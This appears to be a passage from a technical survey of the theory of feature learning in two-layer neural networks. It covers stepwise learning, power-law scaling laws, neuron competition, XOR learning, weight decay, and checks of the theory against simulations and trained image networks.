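The loss of a large network often falls smoothly as a power of training time, which seems inconsistent with sudden drops. Ren and colleagues reconcile the two by giving the features power-law strengths, a_p = p^(−β) with β > 1/2, up to normalisation.

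Suppose that every winner starts with the same squared overlap s_0. The network then learns feature p at time p^β/(8s_0), so by time t it has learned about

p = (8s_0 t)^(1/β)

features. The loss that remains comes from the features it has not learned:

L ≈ ½ Σ_(q>p) q^(−2β) ≈ p^(1−2β)/(2(2β − 1)).

Substituting for p gives a loss proportional to

t^(−(2β−1)/β).

For β = 0.8, the exponent is −0.75, so training ten times as long reduces the loss about 5.6-fold. The curve looks smooth because each drop soon becomes small compared with the remaining loss. Learning feature p removes a fraction of roughly (2β − 1)/p of that loss, which for β = 0.8 is about 6% for the tenth feature and 0.6% for the hundredth.

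The full proof also accounts for the random differences between the winners' starting overlaps, which change the loss by at most a constant factor. A network with m neurons can learn only about m features, up to logarithms, so its loss cannot fall below the order of m^(1−2β). If the computing budget is the width times the number of steps, the best choice is to take t proportional to m^β, which balances the limits set by width and training time. For β = 0.8, the loss then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the budget.

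These exponents hold for a fixed step size, which must be small enough for the weakest feature and is therefore smaller than the strong ones need. If the number of samples n is known in advance, the step size can be larger, because it only has to be small enough for the features that can be learned from n samples. Learning p features then takes on the order of p^(2β) samples, and the loss falls as n^(−(2β−1)/(2β)). This curve is flatter because the strong features are learned sooner.

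*Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) extends the link between steps and power laws. It derives sequential learning, plateaus and scaling laws from a single mechanism in a two-layer network where the importance of the features follows a power law.

### Two accounts of stepwise learning

Ren and colleagues prove stepwise learning for one family of targets. Researchers in two other lines of work look for a single description that covers many networks.

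Alternating gradient flows, the framework of Kunin and colleagues, is an algorithm that predicts the steps. A neuron is dormant while it is too small to affect the residual, and active afterwards. The utility of a dormant neuron is the average product of its output and the residual, computed with its weights scaled to length 1. Each dormant neuron's weights move in a direction that increases its utility, and their length grows at a rate set by that utility. In the tied network, a neuron becomes active when twice its utility, added up over time, reaches log(1/σ_0). The active neurons then minimise the loss together, with the dormant ones set to zero. The process repeats with the new residual and utilities. For neuron 1 in the running example, with a starting length of 10⁻⁴, the activation rule predicts time 30, which matches the calculation above.

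Kunin and colleagues prove that the algorithm matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks as the starting weights approach zero. In these networks each neuron handles one input coordinate, and its contribution is the product of two weights. For fully connected linear networks, they only conjecture the sequence of steps. For modular addition with a quadratic activation, they prove that a dormant neuron's utility is highest when its weights form a single wave at the dominant frequency of the input encoding, and that six neurons are enough to fit that frequency as well as possible. To obtain the full sequence of frequencies, they assume that a whole group of neurons activates at once.

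The second account, saddle-to-saddle dynamics, starts from the shape of the loss. A saddle point is a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some direction still lowers the loss. The running example has a saddle where neuron 1 has fitted feature 1 and the other two neurons are exactly zero. Near it, the loss plateaus until another neuron grows.

Zhang and colleagues prove that any stationary point of a narrow network gives a stationary point of a wider one, for example by adding neurons with zero weights. They also prove that gradient flow preserves some exact relations between neurons: a neuron at zero stays at zero, and two identical neurons stay identical. While such a relation holds, the wide network can compute only what a narrower one could. Both results also hold for convolutional, attention-based and deep networks.

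Zhang and colleagues do not prove that training from a random start passes near these saddles in order. They rely instead on the simplified equations near zero, described earlier, and on heuristic arguments for the later steps. They conjecture that the same distinction between linear and quadratic units predicts the behaviour of layers in deep networks. One of their experiments shows that learning in steps does not require small starting weights. A linear network with large starting weights of nearly low rank skipped the first plateau and then learned in steps.

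Two 2026 papers give full proofs for particular networks. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* uses a closed-form solution for linear networks. With time measured in units of log(1/ρ), where ρ is the starting scale, a direction with strength σ in the data enters the prediction at time 1/(2σ). This time is counted from the start of training and does not depend on the other directions, as with the features of Ren and colleagues.

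*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) proves a stepwise limit for plain ReLU networks trained on n perpendicular inputs. Each neuron has a set of examples that activate it at the start and whose labels match the sign of its output weight. The examples in this set that the network has not yet fitted determine the pull on the neuron. When all the labels are ±1, the pull is proportional to the square root of the number of these unfitted examples. The first neuron to become large fits all the examples in its set at once. Like learned features in deflation, these examples then leave the residual, which weakens the pull on every other neuron whose set includes any of them.

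A better starting angle gives a ReLU neuron little lasting advantage, as the growth law showed. Single neurons still outgrow the rest here because neurons respond to different examples and so grow at different exponential rates. As the starting scale tends to zero, even a slight difference in rate leaves the slower neuron negligible when the faster one becomes large. Neurons also keep their growth from earlier plateaus, so which one becomes large next depends on the whole history as well as on the current pulls.

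The required width is only of order log n. The probability that none of the m neurons suits a given example is (3/4)^m, so with 40 neurons, the probability that each of 1,000 examples has a suitable neuron is about 99%. Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples with its sign. Town and colleagues use this to show that the final sum of squared weights is of order √n for bounded labels, the same order as the smallest possible. Their theorem excludes exact ties and describes only the limit as the starting weights approach zero. They leave open whether the proof extends to inputs that are not perpendicular.

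Stepwise learning can also occur when the weights start at ordinary scale. *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies perpendicular features of equal strength, with tied neurons whose starting length is about 1. At this scale, the network's output affects training from the first step, and the neurons never evolve independently. The loss falls in order of Hermite degree as the network fits first the average of the target, then the subspace spanned by the features, and finally the individual features.

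The competition is different in this case because fitting the average fixes the total squared length of all the neurons, so a neuron can grow only if others shrink. Length moves from irrelevant directions into the feature subspace, then from unaligned neurons to aligned ones. The proof requires weight decay, a width of at least d³, slightly more than d³ samples and a brief adjustment of the neurons' learning rates. Zhou and colleagues observed the same stages under ordinary gradient descent with 250 neurons and 20 features.

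### Near-ties

A near-tie between two neurons on one feature breaks the column gap. Both neurons align with the feature before either is large enough to stop the other, so they share it. Their squared lengths add up to a_p, in a ratio that depends on how far apart in time they aligned. For a = 1, a lead of τ units of time gives a ratio of e^(4τ), so a lead of one unit gives about 55 to 1. If the starting squared overlaps are 0.005 and 0.00499, the escape times differ by 0.05 and the neurons end with about 55% and 45% of the feature. The trained network has two large, nearly parallel neurons where the theorem predicts one, but its output and loss are unaffected.

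The row gap fails when one neuron has nearly equal products for two features. Ge and colleagues call such components "bad" because they might grow large without aligning well with either feature, and prove that with high probability none occur. A rough calculation for a single neuron and two features of strength 1 suggests that this danger is small. At the midpoint between the features, where both squared overlaps are ½, any imbalance grows like e^(4t), while the squared length grows only like e^(2t). The squared length takes about 8.5 units of time to grow from 10⁻⁸ to 0.25, during which the imbalance increases by a factor of more than 10¹⁴. The neuron will therefore almost always settle on one feature before it is large. The proof still needs the row gap because the losing overlap must stay small throughout.

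If the threshold gap fails, an unused neuron starts to learn an extra feature at about the time the last of the P* features appears. This lowers the loss further, but it contradicts the claim that every unused neuron stays small.

### Correlated features

When features are not perpendicular, an initial row gap no longer ensures that the leading overlap stays ahead. A neuron that aligns with v_1 has a squared overlap of (v_1 · v_2)² with v_2, however small that overlap was initially. Subtracting one feature also changes how strongly the others pull on the neurons.

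Şimşek and colleagues analyse k equally strong features whose pairwise inner products all equal β, under the correlation loss. They prove that the average of the features changes from a saddle to a minimum when β exceeds c/(c + k), for a constant c. For a single Hermite polynomial of degree q, a second-derivative calculation gives c = q − 2. When q = 4, the threshold is 0.5 for two features and about 0.17 for ten. In their simulations above the threshold, neurons converged to the average instead of to individual features. One can recognise this failure because the neurons all have the same overlap with every feature.

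The squared loss can correct such a mixture later, but training no longer resembles deflation. Ge and colleagues used gradient descent to fit 50 components to a tensor with five non-perpendicular features. After fitting the first direction, training stopped following the sequence of saddles that greedy fitting would produce. Two large components that pointed the same way at iteration 400 had separated by iteration 550, when their cosine was 0.48. The run still converged to the target. With 1,000 components and much smaller initial weights, training behaved almost the same way and still did not follow the greedy order.

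### One neuron that takes two features

The selection rule removes a neuron from consideration once it has learned a feature, because the features are perpendicular and aligning with one eliminates the neuron's overlap with the other. Suppose neuron 1 in the running example had a squared overlap of 0.007 with v_2, the highest of the three neurons. It would still learn feature 1, since 0.005 exceeds 0.5 × 0.007 = 0.0035, and neuron 2 would still learn feature 2.

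In networks without this restriction, one neuron can end up representing two features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Lecomte and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity, where "polysemantic" means that a neuron responds to several unrelated features. They trained a small autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, with n possible features and m hidden neurons. A penalty on the hidden activations pushed each feature to rely on a single neuron. Neurons competed for each feature, but gaining one feature did not make a neuron lose another, so a row gap could not prevent two features from sharing a neuron.

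The expected number of shared (polysemantic) neurons is about n²/(4m). There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and the same neuron has the largest starting weight for both members of a pair with probability 1/m. In half of these cases the two weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU at the output removes the interference and the collision can persist. For n = 256, the formula predicts 64 such neurons at m = 256 and 4 at m = 4,096. The measured counts followed this trend over that range of widths, with a constant close to ¼. Avoiding these collisions by width alone would therefore take on the order of n² neurons.

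The experiment used inputs with exactly one active feature, so sharing a neuron did little harm. Some of these collisions would do more harm on inputs that contain both features at once, and the measured rate may not apply to such inputs. In a trained network, a collision appears as a neuron that responds to unrelated features while other neurons are free. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that such responses alone do not reveal the cause, because a network with more features than neurons also has to share neurons.

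## Keeping the result to the end of training

The arguments about how a single neuron grows hold only while the network's output is small. Once the winning neurons are large, their output makes up much of the residual, and the neurons no longer move independently. With the squared loss this can help the proof, because a feature stops contributing to the gradient once a neuron has fitted it (deflation). The cross-entropy loss stays positive for any finite weights, so every example keeps contributing to the gradient, and memorised noise can keep growing as long as training continues.

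*Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) describes two phases for ReLU networks with strong feature learning. The neurons align first. The loss then falls more noticeably, while the set of inputs that activates each neuron stays nearly fixed, so the network behaves approximately like a linear model. A complete proof has to show that the loss falls in this second phase while the competing neurons and the noise stay comparatively small.

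### A reference point for the second phase

In the patch model of Cao and colleagues, the first stage ends when at least one neuron of each output sign has a signal coefficient γ of at least 2, while all noise coefficients are still tiny. From then on, the loss derivatives g_i depend on every neuron. The proof now tracks the distance between the full set of weights W and a fixed reference point W*, rather than following each coefficient exactly.

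Let ε be the training loss to reach, and write B = log(2q/ε). For a neuron whose output weight has sign b, the reference weights are

w* = w(0) + 2qmB · b μ/|μ|².

So W* adds only the signal direction to the starting weights. Its purpose is to guarantee, for every training example,

y_i W* · ∇f(x_i) ≥ qB,

where the gradient is taken at the current weights. This holds because a winning neuron with the right output sign responds to its signal patch with at least 1, so its σ′ is at least q. The factor m in w* cancels the 1/m in the network's output. The random starting weights contribute only a small error. Since γ never decreases, the same W* works at every later iteration.

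The network is also homogeneous of degree q: multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^q. Differentiating this relation at c = 1 gives

W · ∇f(x_i) = q f(x_i).

Now write z_i = y_i f(x_i) and ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), so that the training loss L is the average of the ℓ(z_i). Combining the two facts gives

∇L · (W − W*) ≥ (q/n) Σ_i g_i (B − z_i).

The function ℓ is convex with slope −g_i at z_i, so its graph lies above the tangent line there, which gives g_i(B − z_i) ≥ ℓ(z_i) − ℓ(B). Since ℓ(B) is at most e^(−B) = ε/(2q), the right-hand side is at least qL − ε/2. The gradient therefore points away from W* whenever L exceeds ε/(2q), even though the loss is not convex in the weights.

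A gradient step changes the squared distance to W* by −2η∇L · (W − W*) + η²|∇L|². Cao and colleagues show that |∇L|² is at most a constant times L, where the constant depends on the patch lengths. For small η, each step then lowers the squared distance by at least

(2q − 1)ηL − ηε.

The squared distance cannot become negative. Let D be the distance at the start of the second stage. Adding up K steps bounds the average loss over them by

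D²/((2q − 1)ηK) + ε/(2q − 1).

With K = D²/(2ηε), this average is at most 3ε/(2q − 1), which is below ε because q > 2, so at least one iteration has a loss below ε.

Every neuron must move about 2qmB/|μ| to reach W*, so D² is of order m³/|μ|², up to logarithmic factors. A reference point that moves only one winning neuron of each sign would satisfy the same inequality and reduce D² by a factor of m.

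### Why the noise stays small

The same sum controls memorisation. The earlier induction for the noise coefficients relied on a bound of order m³/(η|μ|²) on the training loss summed over the second stage. That bound is the average above multiplied by K, which is of order D²/η. (The printed version has |μ|² in the numerator, a misprint.)

For q = 3, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the second stage about 18 times longer but raises the bound on the summed loss by a factor of only 1.85, because that bound depends on ε only through B². The convergence proof uses only the logarithmic cap on the coefficients, and the sharper noise bound comes afterwards, so the argument isn't circular.

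The bound for new data then follows from comparing a new example with training examples that have the same label and therefore the same signal. With high probability, no neuron's response to the noise patch in the new example or in a training example exceeds ½, so their values of y f(x) differ by at most 1. This changes e^(−y f(x)) by at most a factor of e. Converting between this exponential and the loss adds another factor of 2, and 2e is about 5.4, which explains the factor of 6 in the theorem.

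### XOR with both layers trained

The proof of Cao and colleagues keeps the output weights fixed, but in the XOR problem, training those weights helps keep the useful neurons dominant. Glasgow (2024), in *SGD Finds Then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, studies inputs drawn uniformly from {−1, 1}^d with the label y = −x_1x_2. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a ReLU network learns this label from about d examples, while the neural tangent kernel needs on the order of d². For d = 10,000, that is about 10⁴ examples against 10⁸. Glasgow trains both layers with ordinary minibatch SGD, using fresh examples at every step.

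In the plane of the first two coordinates, the inputs lie at four points, ±(1, −1) with label 1 and ±(1, 1) with label −1. A neuron with a positive output weight should align with one of the first two, and a neuron with a negative output weight with one of the others. Write w_sig for a neuron's component along its useful direction and w_⊥ for its component outside the plane. While the network is small and the two layers are balanced, gradient flow gives approximately

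dw_sig/dt = w_sig/√(2π),

and the component along the wrong direction in the plane shrinks at the same rate. This is the growth law with q = 2. The useful component starts about √d times smaller than the whole weight vector, so it takes about 1.25 log d units of time to catch up, or 11.5 for d = 10,000.

Even a small network output could disturb this growth, because the initial pull is only of order |a|/√d. A general bound on the disturbance is |a| divided by a power of log d, which is far too large. Glasgow gets a smaller bound by pairing inputs. Each input is the sum of a part z in the plane and a remainder ξ. The inputs z + ξ and −z + ξ have the same label, and their effects on the neuron's component in the plane nearly cancel unless the ReLU is active on only one of them. The ReLU can be active on only one input when |w · z| is at least |w · ξ|, which is rare at the start. The same rare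 pairs produce the useful pull and most of the disturbance, so the disturbance is small compared with the pull for a substantial fraction of the neurons.

By the end of this phase, each of the four directions has at least a tenth of all neurons with a large component along it. XOR training therefore doesn't produce neuron sparsity in this theorem. This is expected for q = 2, because a neuron's head start does not compound.

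The second phase uses an induction hypothesis that Glasgow calls "signal-heavy". In a set of heavy neurons, the unwanted components are at most a small fraction ζ of the useful one. The margin of a point is the heavy neurons' contribution towards its correct label, and the neurons outside the set have a total squared length of at most ζ times the smallest margin. Under these bounds, the loss derivative depends almost entirely on z. The point with the smallest margin has the largest derivative, so its neurons grow fastest and the four margins even out.

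Each step can increase ζ to at most ζ(1 + 10ηζH), where H is an upper bound on the average squared length of the neurons. The total increase is small, although constants that worsen at every step were among the common errors described earlier. The phase lasts on the order of (log log d)/η steps, so the total relative increase is about 10ζH log log d. This tends to zero as d grows because H is of order log log d and ζ is one over a power of log d.

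Training the output weights matters because it makes a neuron's growth speed proportional to its length. Suppose a heavy neuron has length 1 and a light one has length 0.01. If both layers train and the two neurons grow at the same relative rate, the ratio of their lengths stays at 100. With fixed output weights of equal size, both lengths could grow at the same constant speed. After each has gained 1, the lengths are 2 and 1.01, and many light neurons together could affect the output. Glasgow's remark on this point is about the method of proof and does not show that training with fixed output weights would fail.

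### XOR without a margin

In Glasgow's setting, no input lies near the boundary between the classes. Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, use Gaussian inputs and the label −sgn(x_1x_2) instead. Inputs can then lie arbitrarily close to the coordinate axes, where the label changes, so a bound for the worst input is useless. Neurons also grow at different rates.

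Braun and Imaizumi therefore group the neurons into four blocks, one for each direction, and follow the average of |a||w_sig| in each block. While the network is small, the probability distributions of the four blocks differ only by a rotation, so the averages stay nearly equal. Later, the network is close to an ideal one with four equal blocks of size N. With μ_1 = (1, −1)/√2 and μ_2 = (1, 1)/√2, the ideal network's output is

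N(|μ_1 · x| − |μ_2 · x|) = −sgn(x_1x_2) · √2 N · min(|x_1|, |x_2|).

It has the correct sign everywhere, and its size is proportional to the distance from the nearer axis.

At each step, N grows by a factor of about 1 + 2ηg, where g is the loss derivative averaged over all inputs, weighted by a neuron's response. This "average margin" falls as N grows, because only inputs near the axes still have a large loss. Braun and Imaizumi say it is of order 1/N³. A direct calculation gives 1/N² instead, since the ideal network's loss is proportional to 1/N for large N. The argument that N keeps growing uses only the lower bound on g, which still holds.

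The theorem needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, and guarantees a loss of order 1/√(log log d) at one stopping time. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.6 for d = 10⁶ and 0.4 for d = 10¹⁰⁰, so the bound gives little information at practical sizes. A more useful corollary is that, with high probability, the network correctly classifies a new input that is more than a fixed distance from both axes.

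### Several neurons on one feature

When several neurons share a feature, their directions may take a long time to merge. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, study the simplest case, where the target is one ReLU neuron, σ(v · x), the inputs are Gaussian, and the network is a sum of n ReLU neurons with output weights fixed at 1. The loss falls exponentially in the number of steps T when n = 1, but only like T⁻³ when n ≥ 2. They prove the T⁻³ upper bound for gradient descent and a matching lower bound for gradient flow.

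Two neurons placed symmetrically on either side of v, each at a small angle θ, show why. Take |v| = 1. The sum of the two weight vectors converges to v exponentially fast. The network is then exact on every input that activates both neurons or neither. An error remains only on inputs that activate one of the two, which are a fraction of order θ of all inputs. The error there is of order θ, so the loss is of order θ · θ² = θ³. With the constants,

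L ≈ θ³/(6π) and dθ/dt ≈ −θ²/π.

The angle therefore shrinks like π/t, and the loss approaches π²/(6t³). Reducing the angle from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 31 units of time, and halving it again takes 63. A single neuron reaches a loss of 10⁻¹² in roughly 28 units of time, while the pair takes about 12,000.

The slowdown disappears if all the neurons start exactly parallel to v or equal to one another, which happens with probability zero under random initialization. For a smooth activation, the errors of the two neurons cancel to first order in θ, leaving a loss of order θ⁴. The same calculation then predicts a rate of T⁻², and Xu and Du cite experiments that found this rate for one such activation.

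The proof of the upper bound shows that the gradient is at least a constant times L^(2/3). Gradient descent then lowers L at a rate of at least order L^(4/3), so the loss after T steps is at most of order T⁻³. An earlier lower bound on the gradient, proportional to L, gave only T⁻¹. At the T⁻³ rate, the gradients are of order 1/t², and their sum over all remaining steps is finite, whereas gradients of order 1/t would have an infinite sum. The finite sum limits how far the weights can move, so no neuron can shrink back to zero, where the loss is not smooth, and the theorem holds at every later time.

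The theorem requires a starting scale below n^(−4226)|v|/√d, up to a constant factor. For two neurons, n^(−4226) is about 10^(−1272). Only the proof appears to need such a small scale, since Xu and Du observed a convergence rate close to T⁻³ in simulations with a starting scale of 0.1.

Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, extend the result to k perpendicular target neurons of equal length. They divide training into three phases:

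| Phase | Duration in steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | order ε_1²/η | Every neuron is within an angle of order ε_1 of its target |
| Growth | order log(1/ε_2)/η | The neurons on each target together nearly reach its length |
| Local convergence | all later steps | The loss falls like T⁻³ |

Here ε_1 and ε_2 are small constants. In the growth phase, all neurons on the same target lengthen at nearly the same speed because their output weights are fixed. This is the growth law with q = 1, so a longer neuron's relative lead shrinks. With ten neurons on a target, each has between 1/40 and 4/10 of the target's length for the rest of training. The network learns the right directions but uses many neurons for each.

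The theorem does not cover the search for features, because it assumes that each neuron starts with a constant overlap with one target and almost none with the others. In high dimension, a random start does not satisfy this assumption. The theorem also assumes that each target attracts a similar number of neurons.

Adding a single neuron can avoid the slow merging. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) adds one neuron to a network that already has m. After a delay of order m, the new neuron's weights converge exponentially to their best values. This convergence requires a suitable initialization, because the neuron could get stuck in other local minima.

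### What weight decay changes

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to λ times the sum of the squared weights. When the two layers are balanced, this equals a penalty on the total neuron strength, the sum of |a_j||w_j|. For the symmetric pair above, the total strength needed to produce v is 1/cos θ, or about 1 + θ²/2. The penalty therefore adds a pull proportional to λθ, which is stronger than the θ² pull of the loss once θ is well below λ. The angle should then shrink exponentially. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) observed this in a ReLU network with 200 neurons, trained on four samples for 80,000 epochs. The neurons' sizes had nearly settled by epoch 16,000, while the angles within each of two groups kept shrinking at a roughly exponential rate. However, a constant penalty also shifts the minimum, so the network no longer fits the target exactly.

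Zhou and Ge remove this shift by halving λ after each round of training. Their target neurons need not be perpendicular. Output weights may have either sign, so two neurons with the same direction and opposite output weights can cancel. Weight decay shrinks such pairs, which the squared loss alone would not do.

Let ζ now be the gap between the penalised loss and its minimum over networks of any width. Zhou and Ge prove that if you multiply each neuron's strength by its squared angle to the nearest target, the sum over all neurons is at most of order ζ/λ, so a strong neuron must be well aligned. Gradient descent makes progress while ζ is between about λ² and λ^(9/5). Each round ends with ζ near λ², and λ is then halved. If λ is small, ζ is still below the new upper limit, so the next round can start.

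The time to reach a loss of ε is of order 1/ε², so the guaranteed loss falls only like t^(−1/2), much slower than t⁻³, but the theorem covers more general targets. The theorem also depends on how training reaches the local phase. The algorithm takes one gradient step, solves a convex problem for the output weights with the directions fixed, and then trains both layers together.

### What to check in a theorem

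These results differ in when their guarantees hold and in which algorithm they describe.

| Result | Guaranteed loss | When it holds | Layers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | ε | Some iteration up to a time T | First |
| Glasgow | One over a power of log d | Some iteration up to order log(d)/η | Both together |
| Braun and Imaizumi | Order 1/√(log log d) | One stopping time | Both together |
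| Xu and Du | Order T⁻³ | Every later iteration | First |
| Zhu and colleagues | Order T⁻³ | Every later iteration | First |
| Zhou and Ge | ε | End of the penalty schedule | Output weights alone, then both |

A theorem that guarantees a small loss at some iteration does not rule out a larger loss later. In the setting of Cao and colleagues, the test bound applies at any iteration up to T where the training loss is at most 1, so one can find a good iteration by watching the training loss. Their noise bound holds at every iteration up to T.

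Glasgow's hypothesis cannot hold forever, because it requires ζ to be at most e^(−10H), and driving the cross-entropy loss to zero makes the weights, and therefore H, grow without bound. The theorem of Ren and colleagues covers a period of training that ends when the network has learned the last of the chosen features. Unused neurons may learn more features after that.

**Joint or separate training.** Freezing the output weights changes the growth law, so a theorem about training one layer may predict a different division of the target among the neurons than joint training produces. Training the layers in turn can also remove the interactions that make the second phase difficult. Cornacchia and Massoulié's layerwise method fixes the directions before the output weights grow, so the directions cannot drift.

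**Resets and truncation.** The pseudocode often contains steps that the theorem's summary omits. Cornacchia and Massoulié draw new random biases between their two phases, Ge and colleagues use restarts, and Li and colleagues use a length threshold. Zhou and Ge subtract the constant and linear parts of the target before training, and rescale the two layers to equal size before the final phase. If the proof uses such a step to keep the competing neurons small, the theorem does not show that plain gradient descent would keep them small.

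## Checking the theory against simulations and trained networks

Several of the theorems hold only in dimensions far beyond any real dataset, so the proofs don't show whether their predictions hold at ordinary sizes. For Gaussian inputs, a short program can test most steps of the argument one by one. Trained image networks give weaker evidence, because nobody knows the true features in advance.

### A simulation of the tied network

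The tied network of Ren and colleagues is a convenient test case. When h is the fourth Hermite polynomial, the population loss depends only on lengths and inner products, so a program can compute exact gradients without drawing any inputs. At regular intervals it should record

- the squared overlap s_jp of every neuron j with every feature p,
- the squared length |w_j|² of every neuron,
- the remaining pull of every feature, R_p = a_p − Σ_j |w_j|² s_jp²,
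- the loss.

R_p is the average product of the residual and h(v_p · x), so it measures how much of feature p the network has not yet fit. The loss alone would be a poor measure of progress because it hardly changes until some neuron becomes large.

Before training starts, the experimenter should apply the selection rule to the starting weights and write down the predicted winners and escape times. With time measured as the step size multiplied by the number of steps, the earlier formulas predict these plots:

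| Plot against time | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 1/s for a winner and its feature | A straight line of slope −8a_p that comes close to zero at the escape time |
| 1/s for a competing neuron on the same feature | A parallel line that levels off when R_p reaches zero |
| log \|w\|² for a winner | Flat until escape, then slope 4a_p, then level at log a_p |
| log \|w\|² for a competing neuron | Almost flat throughout |
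| Loss | Flat stretches separated by drops of a_p²/2 |

In the running example with d = 10,000, neuron 1 should escape along v_1 at time 625 and neuron 2 along v_2 at time 947. If the squared lengths start at 10⁻⁸, the loss should drop from 0.5 to 0.18 around time 630 and to nearly zero around time 955. Neuron 3's squared overlap with v_1 should rise from 1.5/d to about 3.8/d and stop there.

Changing one setting at a time tests individual steps of the proof. A tenfold smaller starting scale should leave the escape times unchanged and delay neuron 1's growth in length by about 1.4 time units. At a large enough starting scale, the lines in the 1/s plot will bend before escape, which shows that the neurons no longer evolve independently. Increasing the width from 10 to 1,000 neurons should cut the first escape time to about a third, because the best starting overlap improves. Halving the step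 size should barely change the results. If they change noticeably, the original steps were too large for the comparison with gradient flow.

Testing online SGD requires a smaller dimension. For neurons 1 and 3, the earlier formula gives about 10¹³ examples at d = 10,000 but about 260 million at d = 300, ignoring constants. At d = 100, however, the test would fail because neuron 3 would align with v_1 before neuron 1 was large enough to stop it. The plot should show the fraction of runs in which the predicted neuron wins. This fraction should approach 1 as the step size falls well below δ²a/d², where δ is the winner's relative lead. About 100 runs are enough to estimate a failure probability of 0.1 to within 0.03.

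The patch model is more suitable for a fixed training set, and the program should record the signal coefficient γ and the largest noise coefficient. With a ReLU raised to the power q, the test error should depend on n and the SNR mainly through n · SNR^q. Test-error curves for different SNRs should therefore roughly coincide when plotted against n · SNR^q.

Two controls test the mechanism. The first replaces h with a degree-2 polynomial. Neurons on the same feature should then keep the ratios between their overlaps while the overlaps are small, so no winner should emerge. The second replaces the squared loss with the correlation loss, which should remove deflation. In the earlier example with strengths 1 and 0.5, neuron 2 would then align with v_1 instead of v_2.

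### The scaling-law simulation

Ren and colleagues used exact population gradients to test their scaling law. Their target had 1,024 features in 2,048 dimensions, with strengths proportional to p^(−0.8), and they trained networks of several widths with a fixed step size. By the earlier calculation, the lowest loss attainable with a given computing budget (width times number of steps) should fall as the budget to the power −1/3. (The paper prints the exponent without its minus sign.)

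The measured loss curves followed a smooth power law and then levelled off at a value set by the width. The slope of the lowest loss was slightly steeper than predicted, which Ren and colleagues attribute to the finite number of features. A rough calculation supports this explanation. With infinitely many features, the loss remaining after the network learns the first p is proportional to p^(−0.6). With 1,024 features, it is proportional to p^(−0.6) − 1024^(−0.6). At p = 100, subtracting the second term reduces the loss by a quarter and steepens the local slope from −0.6 to about −0.8.

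This agreement extends beyond the theorem, which allows the number of features to grow only as a small power of d. But Ren and colleagues compared only the slopes, because the idealised law does not hold exactly at this dimension. The simulation also uses exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, so it does not test the predicted dependence on the number of examples. A slope also cannot show which neurons produced it. Ren and colleagues note that their exponent for the number of examples also appears in analyses of SGD on linear models, which learn no features. Distinguishing feature learning from this linear explanation requires the record of overlaps.

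### Lottery tickets in image networks

The idea that some neurons win because of their starting weights has a precedent in work on pruning, the removal of unneeded weights from a trained network. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin reported that a large, randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that reaches similar accuracy when trained alone. They found these subnetworks by training the full network and removing its smallest weights. A subnetwork matched the full network's accuracy only if it restarted from its original starting values.

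The lottery ticket hypothesis is that these subnetworks, or tickets, exist. Pinson distinguishes it from the lottery ticket conjecture that gradient descent selects them by making their weights grow. Only the conjecture is about training dynamics, and several earlier findings that Pinson cites are consistent with it. Researchers can identify tickets early in training, the signs of the starting weights matter more than their exact values, and a ticket found on one dataset can work on a similar one. However, a ticket consists of individual weights, and pruning may remove only some of a neuron's weights, so the existence of a ticket doesn't show that whole neurons stayed near their starting values.

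In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li illustrate how neurons win features with a figure of AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10. In their theorem, the neurons win their features while accuracy is still around 50%. AlexNet can be compared with the theorem only loosely, because the true dictionary of image features is unknown. One could instead measure how similar each neuron's weights are to their final values during training, but that similarity increases in almost any training run, whatever determined the final direction.

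The same paper tests the data model more directly. Allen-Zhu and Li reconstructed images from the first-layer features of an AlexNet they had trained on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool the network. On average, a reconstruction used only about 4% of the features. Features from ordinary training gave less sparse reconstructions, as expected if ordinary training leaves a small mixture of other features in each neuron. These results support the sparse dictionary as a rough description of images, but they do not show how training produced the features.

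### Ten networks, averaged or trained together

If the random start decides which features a network learns, networks with different starts should make different mistakes, and averaging their outputs should improve accuracy. In their ensemble paper, Allen-Zhu and Li compare averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks with training the sum of ten networks as a single large network. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, for three versions of the ResNet image classifier.

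| | ResNet-34 | ResNet-34-2 | ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network (mean of ten) | 71.66% | 77.01% | 81.51% |
| Average of ten networks trained separately | 76.85% | 81.48% | 84.69% |
| Sum trained as one network | 68.88% | 72.99% | 81.83% (four networks) |

Their explanation assumes that each class has several features. Suppose that 80% of the images in a class show two features, 10% show only the first and 10% show only the second. A network that learns the first feature can use it to classify 90% of the training images, which then contribute little to the gradient. The remaining 10% are too few for the network to learn the second feature, so it memorises them. It fits the whole training set but classifies only 90% of new images correctly.

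Which feature a network learns depends on its random start. The chance that ten separately trained networks all learn the same feature of a given class is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%, so their average almost always responds to both features. When the sum is trained as one network, all ten parts share one residual. Once any part learns one feature, most images stop contributing to the gradient for every part, so the sum should do about as well as a single network. This prediction fits the ResNet-28-10 result, but it does not explain why the sum did three to four points worse than a single network in the other two cases.

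In the kernel regime, by contrast, training the sum of ten models on CIFAR-100 gave higher accuracy than training them separately and averaging them. The best single model reached 31.9%, the average 38.3%, and the jointly trained sum 41.5%. These models only reweight fixed random features, so fitting all the features jointly can do better than averaging separate fits.

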